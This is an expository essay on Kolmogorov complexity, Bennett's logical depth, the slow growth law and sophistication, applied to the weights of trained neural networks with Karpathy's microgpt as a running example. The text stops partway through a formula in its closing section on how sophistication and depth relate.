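# Logical depth and trained neural networks: short to specify, long to unfold

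## Programs, descriptions and training runs

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is the computation that sets the weights through repeated small corrections on examples. People write the training program but not the weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights. Anyone with a copy of the network can look up every weight and follow every arithmetic operation, so in one sense the description is complete. Even so, Lillicrap and Kording write that neither they nor anyone they know can explain how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

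So the same object has a short description that people understand and a long one that they do not, and producing the long one from the short one takes a great deal of computing. Algorithmic information theory, which dates from the 1960s, measures how short a description of an object can be. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, later added a measure of how long a computer needs to produce the object from a short description, and named it logical depth. Applying either measure to a neural network requires specifying what counts as a description and what counts as a training run.

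### The shortest program for a string

In this theory, a description of an object is a computer program that outputs the object and then stops. The object must be a string of bits, but any file on a disk qualifies, including a file of network weights.

The usual model of a computer here is the Turing machine, which has a tape of cells that each hold a 0, a 1 or a blank, a head that scans one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules. Each rule has the form "in this state, on seeing this symbol, write something or move one cell, then go into that state", and the machine halts when no rule applies. Because the list of rules is finite, one can write it as a string of bits and number all possible machines T₁, T₂ and so on. A universal machine U takes a number i and an input x, and does whatever Tᵢ would do with x. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) sketches how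 U reconstructs the rules of Tᵢ from i, stores them on its tape, and then carries them out one by one. Any general-purpose programming language can do the same, given unlimited memory.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U output x and halt:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. Running time plays no part in the definition, so a program that takes a century to run counts the same as one of equal length that takes a second.

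The definition depends on the choice of U, but only to a limited extent. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, show this with two programming languages. Putting a Java-to-LISP compiler, itself written in LISP, in front of the shortest Java program for x gives a LISP program for x that is longer by the length of the compiler. The same works in the other direction, so the two complexities differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x. The constant can be large, so it means little to say that a particular short string has a complexity of, say, 35 bits. A compiler of a few million bits hardly matters for a network whose weights fill billions of bits, but it could be much longer than the rest of the description of a toy network.

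Three strings show the range of cases. Each one below gives the first twenty bits of a string that goes on for a million.

- `01010101010101010101` has an obvious rule, and "print 01 half a million times" is a complete program for it.
- `10110101000001001111` looks patternless, but these are the binary digits of the square root of 2, an example from Zurek (1989), in *Algorithmic randomness and physical entropy*. A short program computes as many of them as one likes.
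- `11010011100010110010` could be a record of coin tosses. If it is, then almost certainly no program for the full string is much shorter than the string.

A program can still produce the coin tosses by containing the million bits verbatim and copying them out. Bennett calls this a print program in *Complexity in the Universe*. Every string has one, and it always runs fast. It is slightly longer than the string because it also has to mark where the quoted bits end. A standard code that marks its own end takes about n + 2 log₂ n + 1 bits for a string of n bits, so a million bits need about 41 extra, plus a fixed number for the instruction to print. K(x) therefore exceeds the length of x by at most this small overhead.

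Nearly all sequences of coin tosses have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but only 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ − 1 programs with fewer than n − c bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2ᶜ can be shortened by more than c bits. For c = 10, that is fewer than one in a thousand. A file of weights that can be produced by a much shorter program therefore belongs to a very small minority of the files of its size.

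There is no general way to compute K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Grünwald and Vitányi prove this by contradiction. Suppose some program could compute K. Then another program could use it to go through all strings in order and output the first whose complexity is at least m. This second program needs a fixed part plus about 2 log₂ m bits to state m. For m equal to a million, it would take some forty bits plus a constant to output a string that has no program shorter than a million bits. For large enough m, the program is shorter than m bits whatever the size of its fixed part, which is a contradiction. K can still be bounded from above, because any program that outputs x shows that K(x) is at most the length of that program. A file compressor such as gzip provides only this kind of bound. Similarly, a working recipe for a network's weights proves that they have a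 description of that length, but there is no general method for showing that no shorter one exists.

The 100 lines of code that Lillicrap and Kording mention do not contain the images. As they point out, most of the information in a working model comes from the world, which does not compress well. Comparing the code with the millions of weights therefore requires a measure that sets the data aside, such as conditional complexity. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. If x is a record of a million coin tosses and y is the same record with every 0 and 1 exchanged, then K(x) is about a million bits, while K(x|y) is tiny because the program only has to flip every bit of y. If y has nothing to do with x, the program can ignore it, so being given y never raises the complexity by more than a constant.

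For a network with weights w and training data D, the two quantities stand in this relation, up to a logarithmic term:

K(w) ≤ K(D) + K(w|D)

One can describe the weights by describing the data and then how to get from the data to the weights. Short training code implies only that K(w|D), the complexity of the weights given the data, is small. Whether K(w) is also small depends on how large and how compressible D is.

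### A training run as a program

*microgpt* (2026), by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, presents about the smallest complete example of a training run. It is a single file of 200 lines of Python that trains and then runs a GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT. The script uses no outside libraries, so the file contains all the code except the Python interpreter. The network trains on 32,000 names, and its task is to predict each next letter of a name. Most of the figures that follow come from The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), a summary of Karpathy's guide.

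The architecture is the arrangement of multiplications and additions that turns an input into an output. The programmer fixes it in advance, but it doesn't determine the values of the weights. Microgpt has 4,192 weights, which start out as random numbers.

The loss measures how badly the current weights predict the next symbol. At each position in a name, microgpt assigns a probability to each of 27 symbols (the 26 letters and a marker for the edge of a name). The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. Training starts with a loss of about 3.3, or ln 27, which is the loss from guessing evenly among all 27 symbols. It ends at about 2.37, roughly the loss from guessing evenly among eleven.

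What brings the loss down is gradient descent. The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. Each step of training moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇L(wₜ; Bₜ)

Here wₜ stands for all the weights after t steps, L for the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. Bₜ is the batch, the small set of examples on which the program computes the gradient at that step. In microgpt a batch is one name, and the run takes 1,000 steps. The script uses the Adam optimizer, a common refinement of the formula that adjusts each weight according to running averages of its past gradients. Larger projects save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intermediate steps, usually with those running averages so that training can resume from there.

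A training run can be treated as a program with a definite output even though it uses random numbers, because a formula generates the whole sequence from a starting value, the random seed. The annotated guide *How a GPT Works Line by Line* explains the line in microgpt that sets the seed to 42, so that every run makes the same "random" choices in the same order. On large clusters, fixing the seed is not enough. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can alter the last digits, and two runs that add in different orders can drift apart. A full training recipe therefore consists of the code, the settings, the data and their order, the seed, and the numerical conventions. Running the recipe again with all of these fixed (a replay) yields the same weights.

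Most of the running time comes from repetition, which takes very little code to specify. Changing the number of steps in microgpt from 1,000 to 1,000,000 adds three characters to the program and makes it run a thousand times as long. Karpathy remarks that his file holds the full algorithm and that "everything else is just efficiency". This is true for Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores running time, but logical depth measures running time, so efficiency is central to it.

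Developers train commercial chatbots with the same loop on a larger scale. According to a summary of the guide on MarketNews, microgpt trains in about a minute on a laptop, while production models have billions of weights and train on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), then go through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning continues the loop on a smaller set of examples that show the kind of answer the developers want. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a person or program scores them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely.

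Reinforcement learning complicates the recipe somewhat. If the scorer is a program, it is part of the code. If the scorer is a person, or if the model acts on a live website during training, the code cannot regenerate the outside responses, so a replay needs a record of them. Those responses count as data, even though nobody had them when the run began.

### Finding, rebuilding and analyzing

Bennett calls an object deep only if no shortcut leads to it from a concise description. The thesis is that trained networks are deep in this sense because they have short recipes that take a very long computation to carry out, and no much faster method produces the same network. On this view, a good explanation of what a network does must therefore include the history of its training. Any of these steps could be wrong. The recipe may no longer be short once the data are counted as part of it. Someone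 may find a faster way to produce the weights, or a network that is just as good. The conclusion about explanation also needs its own argument, because a person who already has the weights can study them without asking where they came from.

The "deep" in deep learning refers to the number of layers in a network, not to logical depth. *Deep Learning Works in Practice. But Does it Work in Theory?* (2018) does apply Bennett's notion to deep learning. It conjectures that everyday data have large logical depth, and that networks with more layers can compute functions of larger depth. These conjectures are about the data and what a network computes when it runs, rather than the depth of the weights that training produces.

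Much of the confusion about the thesis comes from failing to distinguish the work needed to find a network from the work needed to rebuild it or to analyze it.

Developers look for a recipe that produces a good network by trying out architectures, settings and mixtures of data, and discarding the runs that fail. The final recipe shows very little of this search, even when the search was long. If a team trains a hundred networks that differ only in their random seed and keeps the best one, the search takes a hundred runs, but the recipe for the chosen network names a single seed, and one run reproduces it.

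Rebuilding a network means running its training recipe to produce the weights. Logical depth concerns the computation this takes, which is necessary only for someone who has the recipe but not the weights. Anyone with the weights can copy the file, which is equivalent to running the print program, a long program that runs quickly. Reproducing the exact weights, bit for bit, is a stricter target than producing a network that behaves the same way within some tolerance, and the looser target might take much less computation to reach.

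Analysis starts from the weights that rebuilding produces and tries to work out how they generate the behavior. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) treats a succinct algorithm for a network as a strong form of explainability, since it would show that the network has a structure describable well above the level of single parameters. A training recipe is also succinct, but it doesn't explain the network in this way because it specifies how to obtain the weights without describing what they do with a picture of a cat. Lillicrap and Kording imagine an intermediate language in which people could write a powerful image recognizer directly, with no learning procedure, though they knew of no such language in 2019. It would make analysis easier and also provide a shortcut to the behavior.

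An object that is quick to produce can still be very hard to analyze. A computer encrypts a message in an instant, yet someone who sees only the encrypted text may never work out what it says. An object can also take a long computation to produce and be easy to understand. Lillicrap and Kording note that tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games and that three rules are enough never to lose. A program could work through every one of those games and arrive at three rules that a child can follow.

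## Logical depth and the slow growth law

In *Logical Depth and Physical Complexity*, the 1988 paper that set out the standard definition of logical depth, Bennett rejected measuring how long an object takes to unfold by the running time of its shortest program, because that measure is unstable. Suppose the shortest program for a file has 1,000 bits and runs for a century, while another program for the same file has 1,001 bits and finishes in a second. The measure gives a century, but a small change to the file or a switch to another programming language can make the faster program the shorter one, and the measure then drops to a second.

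### From the shortest program to the definition

A natural fix is to allow some slack by choosing a number s and taking the running time of the fastest program that outputs the file and is at most s bits longer than the shortest one. Bennett objected that this rule does not account for how many programs output the file. Suppose the shortest program has 1,000 bits, and a coin toss decides each bit of a program. The tosses produce the shortest program with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and any particular 1,040-bit program with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁴⁰. If 2⁴⁰ different 1,040-bit programs all output the file quickly, the tosses are as likely to produce one of them as to produce the shortest program, but a rule with s = 20 excludes them all because they are 40 bits longer than the shortest.

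Adding up probabilities avoids this problem. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett imagines a monkey typing random bits into a universal computer. P(x) is the probability that the computer outputs x and halts, and Pₜ(x) is the probability that it does so within t steps:

Pₜ(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that output x within t steps

A string x is t-deep with b bits of confidence if Pₜ(x)/P(x) < 2⁻ᵇ. This means that when the monkey produces x, the probability that the computation took at most t steps is less than 2⁻ᵇ. For b = 20, this bound is about one in a million, the probability that a fair coin lands tails twenty times in a row.

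The probabilities add up properly only if no program is the beginning of a longer one, so every program has to mark its own end. From here on, K stands for the length of the shortest such program.

The definition Bennett settled on in 1988 returns to single programs, with a different test for which of them to admit:

Dₛ(x) = min { T(p) : U(p) = x and |p| − K(p) < s }

T(p) is the number of steps for which p runs. K(p) is the length of the shortest program that outputs p itself, so |p| − K(p) is the number of bits by which p is compressible. The logical depth of x at significance level s is the least time in which a program compressible by fewer than s bits can compute x. Bennett explains this limit on compressibility in his 2012 essay *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, which treats each program as a hypothesis about how x originated. A program compressible by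 s bits contains s bits of ad hoc assumptions that a more economical hypothesis would avoid.

Bennett's test compares the length of p with K(p), the length of p's own shortest description, rather than with K(x), the length of the shortest description of x. Later papers sometimes blur this distinction. *On the Logical Depth Function and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and colleagues, 2013) uses programs of length K(x) + b in its abstract and K(p) + b in its formal definition. Bennett's test is more lenient than a comparison with K(x). Any program that outputs p needs only a fixed addition to run p and produce x, so K(p) can't be much smaller than K(x). A program within s bits of the shortest program for x therefore always passes, up to a constant, but a longer program may also pass if it is itself incompressible.

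Bennett's final definition and the monkey definition are nearly equivalent. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2017) prove in *On the rate of decrease in logical depth* that switching between them changes the significance level by at most about K(b) bits, the length of a description of the number b. For b = 1,000, this is about a dozen bits plus a constant.

### A string with three programs

Take a string x of nearly a million bits and suppose that only three programs for it matter. The example ignores fixed overheads.

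| Program | Length | Running time | Compressible by |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow program | 1,000 bits | 10¹² steps | 0 bits |
| fast program | 1,040 bits | 10⁶ steps | 40 bits |
| print program | 10⁶ bits | about 10⁶ steps | 999,000 bits |

The slow program is incompressible because a shorter description of it would give a shorter program for x. The print program contains x word for word, so the slow program's 1,000 bits are enough to regenerate it. One can regenerate the fast program by running the slow program to get x, then trying every 1,040-bit program for a million steps each until one outputs x. This also needs only the slow program's 1,000 bits, so 40 of the fast program's 1,040 bits are redundant.

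At s = 20, only the slow program passes, and D₂₀(x) = 10¹². At s = 60, the fast program also passes, and D₆₀(x) = 10⁶. A computer that carries out a billion steps per second would take about 17 minutes to run the slow program and a thousandth of a second to run the fast one. Raising s to a million would let the print program pass too, but the depth would stay the same, since writing out a million bits takes about a million steps.

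The monkey definition gives the same result. P(x) is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and for any time limit between a million and a trillion steps, Pₜ(x) is about 2⁻¹⁰⁴⁰. The ratio Pₜ(x)/P(x) is about 2⁻⁴⁰, which is below 2⁻²⁰ but not below 2⁻⁶⁰. So the string is evidence of a long computation at odds of about a trillion to one, but someone who demands 60 bits of evidence still has to allow that x may have come about quickly.

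If there were 2⁴⁰ fast programs of 1,040 bits instead of one, the search would need another 40 bits to specify which of them to stop at. A typical fast program would then be incompressible and would pass at s = 20, so Bennett's definition would give a depth of 10⁶ at that level. The rule that compares lengths with K(x) would still give 10¹². Nobody knows whether such strings exist. In the discussion after his talk, Bennett described them as "deterministically deep but probabilistically shallow", meaning that the monkey has a fair chance of producing them quickly although no single program for them is both small and fast. The question is closely tied to an equation between time-limited probability and time-limited program length, which Antunes and colleagues list as a major open problem.

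### Random, repetitive and deep strings

A record of a million coin tosses is shallow. No program much shorter than the record can produce it, so the print program is nearly incompressible and passes the test even when s is small. On the machine that Antunes and colleagues use, copying out n bits takes on the order of n log n steps. A string of a million zeros is also shallow, because a short loop can print it quickly.

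A deep string has a short but slow program, and any fast program for it is highly redundant. Bennett says that the second million digits of pi may be deep. They look random, but a small program can produce them by computing the first two million digits and discarding the first million. Proving that they are deep would require ruling out every small program that outputs them faster, including those nobody has thought of. Similarly, a long training run does not prove that a neural network's weights are deep, because a small program that produces them faster might exist.

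Bennett gives a procedure for producing provably deep strings. For some N of at least a few thousand, the procedure simulates all possible programs for up to 2ᴺ steps. For each output, it adds up the probabilities of the programs that produced it. It then prints the first N-bit string, in numerical order, whose total is below 2^(−N/2). Such a string must exist because the totals sum to at most 1, so at most 2^(N/2) of the 2ᴺ candidates can reach the threshold.

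This algorithm describes the chosen string in about log₂ N + c bits, with about log₂ N bits to state N and c bits for the rest. The string's full probability is therefore at least about 2^(−log₂ N − c). Dividing this by its time-bounded probability shows that the string is 2ᴺ-deep with about N/2 − log₂ N − c bits of confidence. For N = 10,000, that is nearly 5,000 bits minus c. Deep strings thus exist without any unproven assumption, but this one will never be produced in practice, because the algorithm needs memory exponential in N and time doubly exponential in N, which Bennett calls "utterly nonphysical".

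### Stored work and evidence of a history

In the 1988 paper, Bennett connects a message's depth with its value to someone who could in principle have worked it out alone. His example is an ephemeris, a table that gives the positions of the moon and planets for every day of a century. It holds no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner the calculation. A record of coin tosses holds far more information but saves no calculation. Li (2024) points out in *There is a deep 1-generic set* that a mathematics paper is deep in the same way as an ephemeris, because its theorems follow from the basic definitions but take a long time to derive. A file of trained weights also saves whoever downloads it from having to do the training run.

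Depth is also evidence about the past. In Bennett's view, a fossil is deep because it is plausible only as the product of a long evolution. A single DNA molecule is enough evidence of such an evolution. Copying an object or padding it with zeros hardly changes its depth.

Logical depth is a property of the finished object, so two identical files have the same depth even if one took a thousand times as long to make. Old rocks contain isotope ratios that reveal their age, but the rocks are shallow if a computer can simulate the aging quickly. Bennett contrasts logical depth with thermodynamic depth, a rival measure that depends on how much energy an object's actual history dissipated. An igneous rock can have high thermodynamic depth and still have little logical depth.

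Depth also does not depend on how many chance events an object's history contained. The 2012 essay describes a thought experiment that replaces every chance event in the earth's past with the output of a pseudorandom formula, much like the seeded random numbers in a training run. Living things in that world would have very little Kolmogorov complexity, since a short program would determine them all, but they would be about as deep as they are in ours.

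Noise lowers the significance of depth, often long before it removes the depth itself. Suppose a million-bit string has a slow program of 1,000 bits and no fast program except the print program. The print program is compressible by 999,000 bits, so the string is deep at any significance level up to that figure. If one percent of the bits are flipped at random, listing their positions takes about 81,000 bits. The shortest program grows to about 82,000 bits, and the print program is then compressible by only 918,000. If ten percent are flipped, about 530,000 bits of significance remain. If each bit is flipped with probability one half, the string becomes random and no significance remains. Bennett describes the same decay in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that update by a fixed rule. Its depth rises at first as patterns build up. After an extremely long time, no evidence of that history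 remains, and a nearly incompressible program can generate the final state directly.

### The slow growth law

A flask of sterile nutrient solution could turn into a bacterial culture without violating the second law of thermodynamics, but in practice this happens only if somebody adds a bacterium. To account for this, Bennett wanted a measure of organization that can rise slowly, as in the origin of life, but not quickly. Several other measures fail this test, including the amount of information that distant parts of an object share. Smashing a piece of glass creates a lot of shared information at once, because every fracture surface matches another.

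A fast process can turn a shallow string into a logically deep one only with low probability. Bennett called this theorem the slow growth law.

For a process without randomness, the argument is short. Let q be a program that turns x into y in T(q, x) steps, and let p be the fastest program for x that passes the test at level s. Put q behind p, so that the computer first produces x and then turns it into y. The joint program is at most |q| bits more compressible than p was, up to a constant, because a fixed procedure can cut p back out of it, so its shortest description cannot be much shorter than p's. It therefore passes the test at a slightly higher level u:

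Dᵤ(y) ≤ Dₛ(x) + T(q, x) + c, with u = s + |q| + c

The output can be deeper than the input by at most the running time of the process. This bound comes with a loss of |q| bits of significance, which is small when the program q is short.

If q contains many random bits, the loss in this formula is too large to be useful, and Bennett's 1988 theorem gives a better bound. Let coin tosses produce q. Then for any k > 0:

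Pr[ Dₛ₊ₖ(y) > Dₛ(x) + T(q, x) + c ] < 2^(−k + c′)

The constants c and c′ depend only on the universal machine. For k = 30, the chance that the output is deeper than the running time allows is about a constant times one in a billion.

The proof again appends q to p. Suppose q is one of the rare programs that make y too deep. The joint program then computes y in less time than y's depth at level s + k, so it must fail the test at that level, which means it is compressible by at least s + k bits. A string compressible by m bits is at least 2ᵐ times as likely to come out of the monkey's computer as to come up in coin tosses. So if the rare programs have total probability μ, the computer outputs their joint programs with total probability at least about 2^(s + k − |p|) · μ. But a fixed addition makes a computer that outputs a joint program output p alone, so this total is at most a constant times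 the probability of p. That probability is at most about 2^(s − |p|), because p is compressible by fewer than s bits. Together, these bounds give μ ≤ 2⁻ᵏ, up to a constant.

There is a version of the law for infinite sequences. Bienvenu and Porter (2024), in *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth*, call a sequence X strongly deep if, for every computable time limit t,

Kᵗ(first n bits of X) − K(first n bits of X) → ∞ as n grows

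Here Kᵗ is the length of the shortest program that finishes within the limit. If a procedure that is guaranteed to finish computes a strongly deep X from some sequence Y, then Y is strongly deep too. Bienvenu and Porter prove this by using the procedure to turn any computable assignment of probabilities to inputs into one for outputs. The ratio of algorithmic probability to computable probability is then at most a constant factor larger for an output than for its input. Bienvenu and Porter also show that a program given unlimited coin tosses has probability zero of computing any strongly deep sequence.

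Because strong depth is defined for infinite sequences, it is of limited use for a weight file, which is finite. No computable sequence is strongly deep, so the full sequence of pi's digits is not, however deep the second million digits may be. A claim about the depth of a weight file needs two numbers, a running time and a significance level.

### Relative depth

The definition extends to the case where a string w is given. The relative depth Dₛ(x|w) is the least time needed to compute x from w with a program that is compressible by fewer than s bits, even given w. Bennett's example uses the bitwise XOR of two strings, which has a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 elsewhere. Let x be deep, let r be a string of coin tosses of the same length, and let y be the XOR of r and x. With high probability, r and y are each patternless and shallow. But recovering x by XORing r and y takes almost no time,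 so by the slow growth law the pair must be about as deep as x. The string y is also deep relative to r, because any nearly incompressible program that computes y from r must carry out the long computation of x.

Two shallow objects can be deeply correlated, and supplying one string as an extra input can lower the depth of another or leave it unchanged. For a trained network, the relevant quantity is usually the depth of the weights relative to the training data. This depth is at most the time needed to rerun the training, at every significance level above the length of the training recipe, excluding the data, because a program cannot be compressed by more than its own length. No comparable argument gives a lower bound.

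### Deep, cryptic, ambitious and wise

Bennett distinguishes depth from three related properties that are easy to mistake for it. A deep object, such as the fossil, takes a long time to produce from a short description.

An object is cryptic if it is computationally hard to find a near-shortest program for it from the object itself. In Bennett's example, a plaintext is cryptic relative to its encrypted text if the cipher is secure only because breaking it takes too much computing. The output of a strong pseudorandom generator is shallow because a short seed produces it quickly, but cryptic because nobody can practically recover the seed from it. A trained network could be hard to analyze because it is cryptic, whether or not it is logically deep.

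An object is ambitious if running it as a program on a universal computer starts a long but finite computation. The shortest program for a deep string is ambitious, but it is also shallow, because it is nearly incompressible and contains no evidence that the computation has been carried out. The microgpt script with its step count raised to a trillion is likewise ambitious before anyone runs it. If depth appears anywhere in training, it appears in the final weights.

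A wise object is deep and makes a large, interesting family of other deep objects shallow relative to it. A table that lists which programs of up to n bits eventually halt would be wise. It would shorten many long computations, such as checking a conjecture that a program could refute by finding a counterexample. Chaitin's omega, the probability that a computer running a random program ever halts, holds the same answers in exponentially less space, since its first n bits determine a table of about 2ⁿ entries. But omega's digits are random and shallow, and extracting an entry from them takes so long that omega saves no work.

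### What nobody can prove about depth

No program can compute the depth of every string, because it would have to decide which short, slow computations eventually halt. One can in principle prove that a string is deep by running all programs up to the time limit and exhibiting a shorter description of each one that outputs the string, though this takes exponential work. Proving that a string is shallow requires a fast program that outputs it and cannot be compressed by s bits, and no general method can prove that a program is incompressible in this sense. A string that looks like noise may be the output of a short program that takes longer to finish than anyone has run it.

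Bennett states this limit without qualification, but it applies only at low significance levels. If a string has a known fast program of 500 bits, we know the string is shallow at every s above 500, since no program is compressible by more than its own length.

Bennett prefers to prove theorems about processes rather than single strings. Nobody can prove that a given long record of coin tosses is incompressible, although a count of the possible shorter programs shows that nearly all such records are. Similarly, if a computer can simulate a physical system in time t, the slow growth law implies that the system is unlikely to produce anything much deeper than t. Lower bounds on depth are harder to prove because they require showing that no equally simple cause could have produced the same result faster.

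This part of the theory depends on an open question about memory and time. A machine with N bits of memory has 2ᴺ possible states, so it can run for up to about 2ᴺ steps without repeating itself. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the problem's size, and PSPACE is the class it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. If the two classes are equal, every exponentially long computation in a small memory has a shortcut of polynomial length. Bennett wrote that, as of 2012, nobody could exhibit a system that provably generates depth more than polynomial in the memory it uses. Most complexity theorists believe that the classes differ, and many hold the stronger belief that cryptographically strong pseudorandom generators exist. If such generators exist, machines with limited memory can produce exponentially deep outputs.

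The choice of computer also matters more for depth than for Kolmogorov complexity, because a different universal machine can change running times by a polynomial. One machine may need t² + 4t + 23 steps for what another does in t. Bennett added in discussion that depth also depends on whether the machine is serial or parallel. A training run spread over thousands of chips takes far fewer parallel steps than serial ones.

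### How far one bit of significance can move the depth

In the example with three programs, the depth fell by a factor of a million when s passed 40, but much larger falls are possible. Antunes and colleagues consider the largest fall in depth that raising the significance level by one bit can cause for strings of n bits. They prove that this fall grows faster than any computable function of n. The only upper bound they give is the Busy Beaver function, the longest running time of any halting program of up to n bits.

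Their argument is based on how far depth falls as the significance level rises. At the lowest significance levels, the depth of some n-bit strings is larger than any computable function of n, since otherwise one could compute K by running all short programs for that long. At a level of about n, the program that simply prints the string qualifies, and the depth is down to about n log n. The two levels are only about n one-bit steps apart, so at least one step must account for at least 1/n of the fall, which is still incomputably large.

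The published proof wrongly assumed that the shortest program for a string is its only incompressible program, an error Vitányi acknowledged in *Corrigendum to "On the rate of decrease in logical depth"* (2019). A longer program can also be incompressible, and it may run much faster. In *Logical depth for reversible Turing machines* (2019), Vitányi argues that the theorem still holds. He starts with machines whose every step can be undone, which output the program along with its result, and then extends the bound to ordinary machines.

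Bennett's provably deep strings lead to the same conclusion. Any computable function can replace 2ᴺ in his algorithm, and the resulting string's depth is at least that function's value at every significance level up to nearly N/2. The depth must still fall to about N log N once the significance level is high enough for the print program to qualify, so at least one of the drops between those levels must be huge.

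These strings are constructed to have a sharp drop in depth, and the theorem does not imply that the weights of a trained network have one. But a statement like "this file has a depth of 10²⁰ steps" means little without a significance level s. If a few extra bits of description would allow a much faster program, the figure depends as much on the choice of s as on the file.

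## Sophistication and other measures of structure

Kolmogorov complexity is highest for a record of coin tosses, which has no structure. Logical depth is low for such a record, but it is a running time, so it doesn't measure how much structure a deep file contains. Several other measures are meant to count structure in bits.

### Two-part descriptions

Take a string x of a million bits in which every bit comes twice in a row, as in 11001111, and suppose that coin tosses decided the 500,000 pairs. The natural description of x has two parts. One is a model that states the regularity (every bit comes twice), and the other is the data that the model leaves open (the 500,000 tosses). Kolmogorov proposed in the 1970s that a model is a finite set S of strings that contains x. Describing S takes K(S) bits, and stating which member of S is x takes log₂|S| bits. Suppose it takes 50 bits to specify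 all strings of a million bits, and 100 bits to specify those with doubled bits:

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| all strings of a million bits | 50 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,050 |
| all such strings with doubled bits | 100 | 500,000 | 500,100 |
| x alone | 500,100 | 0 | 500,100 |

The set of doubled strings and the set that contains only x give equally short totals, but the latter puts all the coin tosses into the model. Sophistication is the size of the smallest model whose total is within c bits of the shortest possible description:

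soph_c(x) = min { K(S) : x ∈ S and K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c }

This is about 100 bits for the doubled string and close to zero for a record of coin tosses, because "any string of this length" is a complete model of such a record.

Moshe Koppel, who coined the term "sophistication" in the 1980s, used programs as models instead of sets. The program must turn the data part into x, and it must halt on every input. Without the halting condition, an interpreter for a programming language could be the model of every string, with the string's entire shortest program as the data. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues report in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) that the definitions with sets, programs and probability distributions agree up to terms logarithmic in the length of x.

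Kolmogorov's structure function shows the whole trade-off between the two parts:

h_x(i) = min { log₂|S| : x ∈ S and K(S) ≤ i }

The structure function h_x(i) is the number of bits still needed to specify x given the best model of at most i bits. For the doubled string, it is a million at i = 50 and 500,000 at i = 100. After that, it falls by only one bit for each bit added to the model, because the only thing left to add is the coin tosses themselves. Sophistication is the smallest i for which i + h_x(i) is within c bits of K(x).

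Some strings have no good model that is much simpler than the string itself, but ordinary processes almost never produce them. In *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) consider any short randomized program that outputs an n-bit string x. Let S be the set of all outputs about as probable as x. Describing S takes little more than the program and about log n bits, and x is almost certainly a typical member of S. So x almost certainly has low sophistication, however complicated it looks. The only known way to construct a highly sophisticated string is a diagonal argument, which builds the string to rule out every simple model.

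Like logical depth, sophistication is unstable. Antunes and colleagues prove that for infinitely many strings, raising c by an amount proportional to log c lowers the sophistication by at least three quarters of the string's length.

### Effective complexity

The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd used a probability distribution P as the model. The entropy of P, written H(P), is the average number of bits needed to single out one outcome. P is a good model of x if K(P) + H(P) is close to K(x), and if x is not much less probable than a typical outcome of P. The effective complexity of x is K(P) for the simplest good model.

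A common objection to effective complexity is that it depends on what one chooses to call random. For example, a network's initial weights look like noise and could be modeled as coin tosses, but if a generator produced them from a seed, they can be described much more briefly by naming the generator and the seed. The formal definition would require this shorter description, so it would count the generator as structure and only the seed as random. Since nobody can compute the formal definition, in practice somebody has to decide what counts as random.

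Aaronson and colleagues discuss this problem for their substitute, apparent complexity, the complexity of an object after its incidental details are smoothed away. They defend their smoothing on physical grounds, since forces act between neighboring particles and large features are easier to see than small ones. There is no such obvious way to smooth a network's weights, because one can reorder the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. Two weights that are adjacent in the file may therefore be unrelated.

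### Measures that charge for time

The computer scientist Leonid Levin combined program length and running time in one number:

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ t : p outputs x within t steps }

Doubling the running time adds as much to the total as one more bit of program. In the earlier example with three programs, the total is 1,000 + 40 = 1,040 for the slow program and 1,040 + 20 = 1,060 for the fast one. The slow program has the lower total because the fast one is 40 bits longer, and running a million times faster offsets only 20 of those bits.

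Levin's measure, Kt, comes from the theory of search. A procedure that runs all programs in parallel, halving a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length, reaches x after about 2^Kt(x) steps. Kt is therefore useful for studying how long it takes to find something, but it barely reflects the computation used in training. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) puts the training of Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, at about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 83, so the entire run adds about as much to Kt as ten characters of code.

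Luís Antunes, Lance Fortnow, Dieter van Melkebeek and N. V. Vinodchandran proposed computational depth, which is the difference between time-bounded and unbounded complexity:

depthᵗ(x) = Kᵗ(x) − K(x)

Kᵗ again allows only programs that finish within t steps, so the difference is the number of extra bits needed to meet the time limit. In the same example, a limit of a million steps rules out the slow program and gives a computational depth of 40 bits. If the print program were the only fast one, the depth would be 999,000 bits. A limit of 10¹² steps gives a depth of zero. Unlike Kt, this measure responds strongly to a long training run if the time limit is shorter than the run and no other short program finishes within the limit.

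### Why sophistication and depth agree

Sophistication is a program length and logical depth a running time, but a change of units makes them nearly equal. The busy-beaver depth of x is the length of the shortest program that halts and runs at least as long as the logical depth of x. Antunes and colleagues prove that some constant e satisfies both of the following for every string x of sufficient length and every c:

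depth^bb_{c + e log|x|}(x) ≤ soph_c(x) + e log|x|

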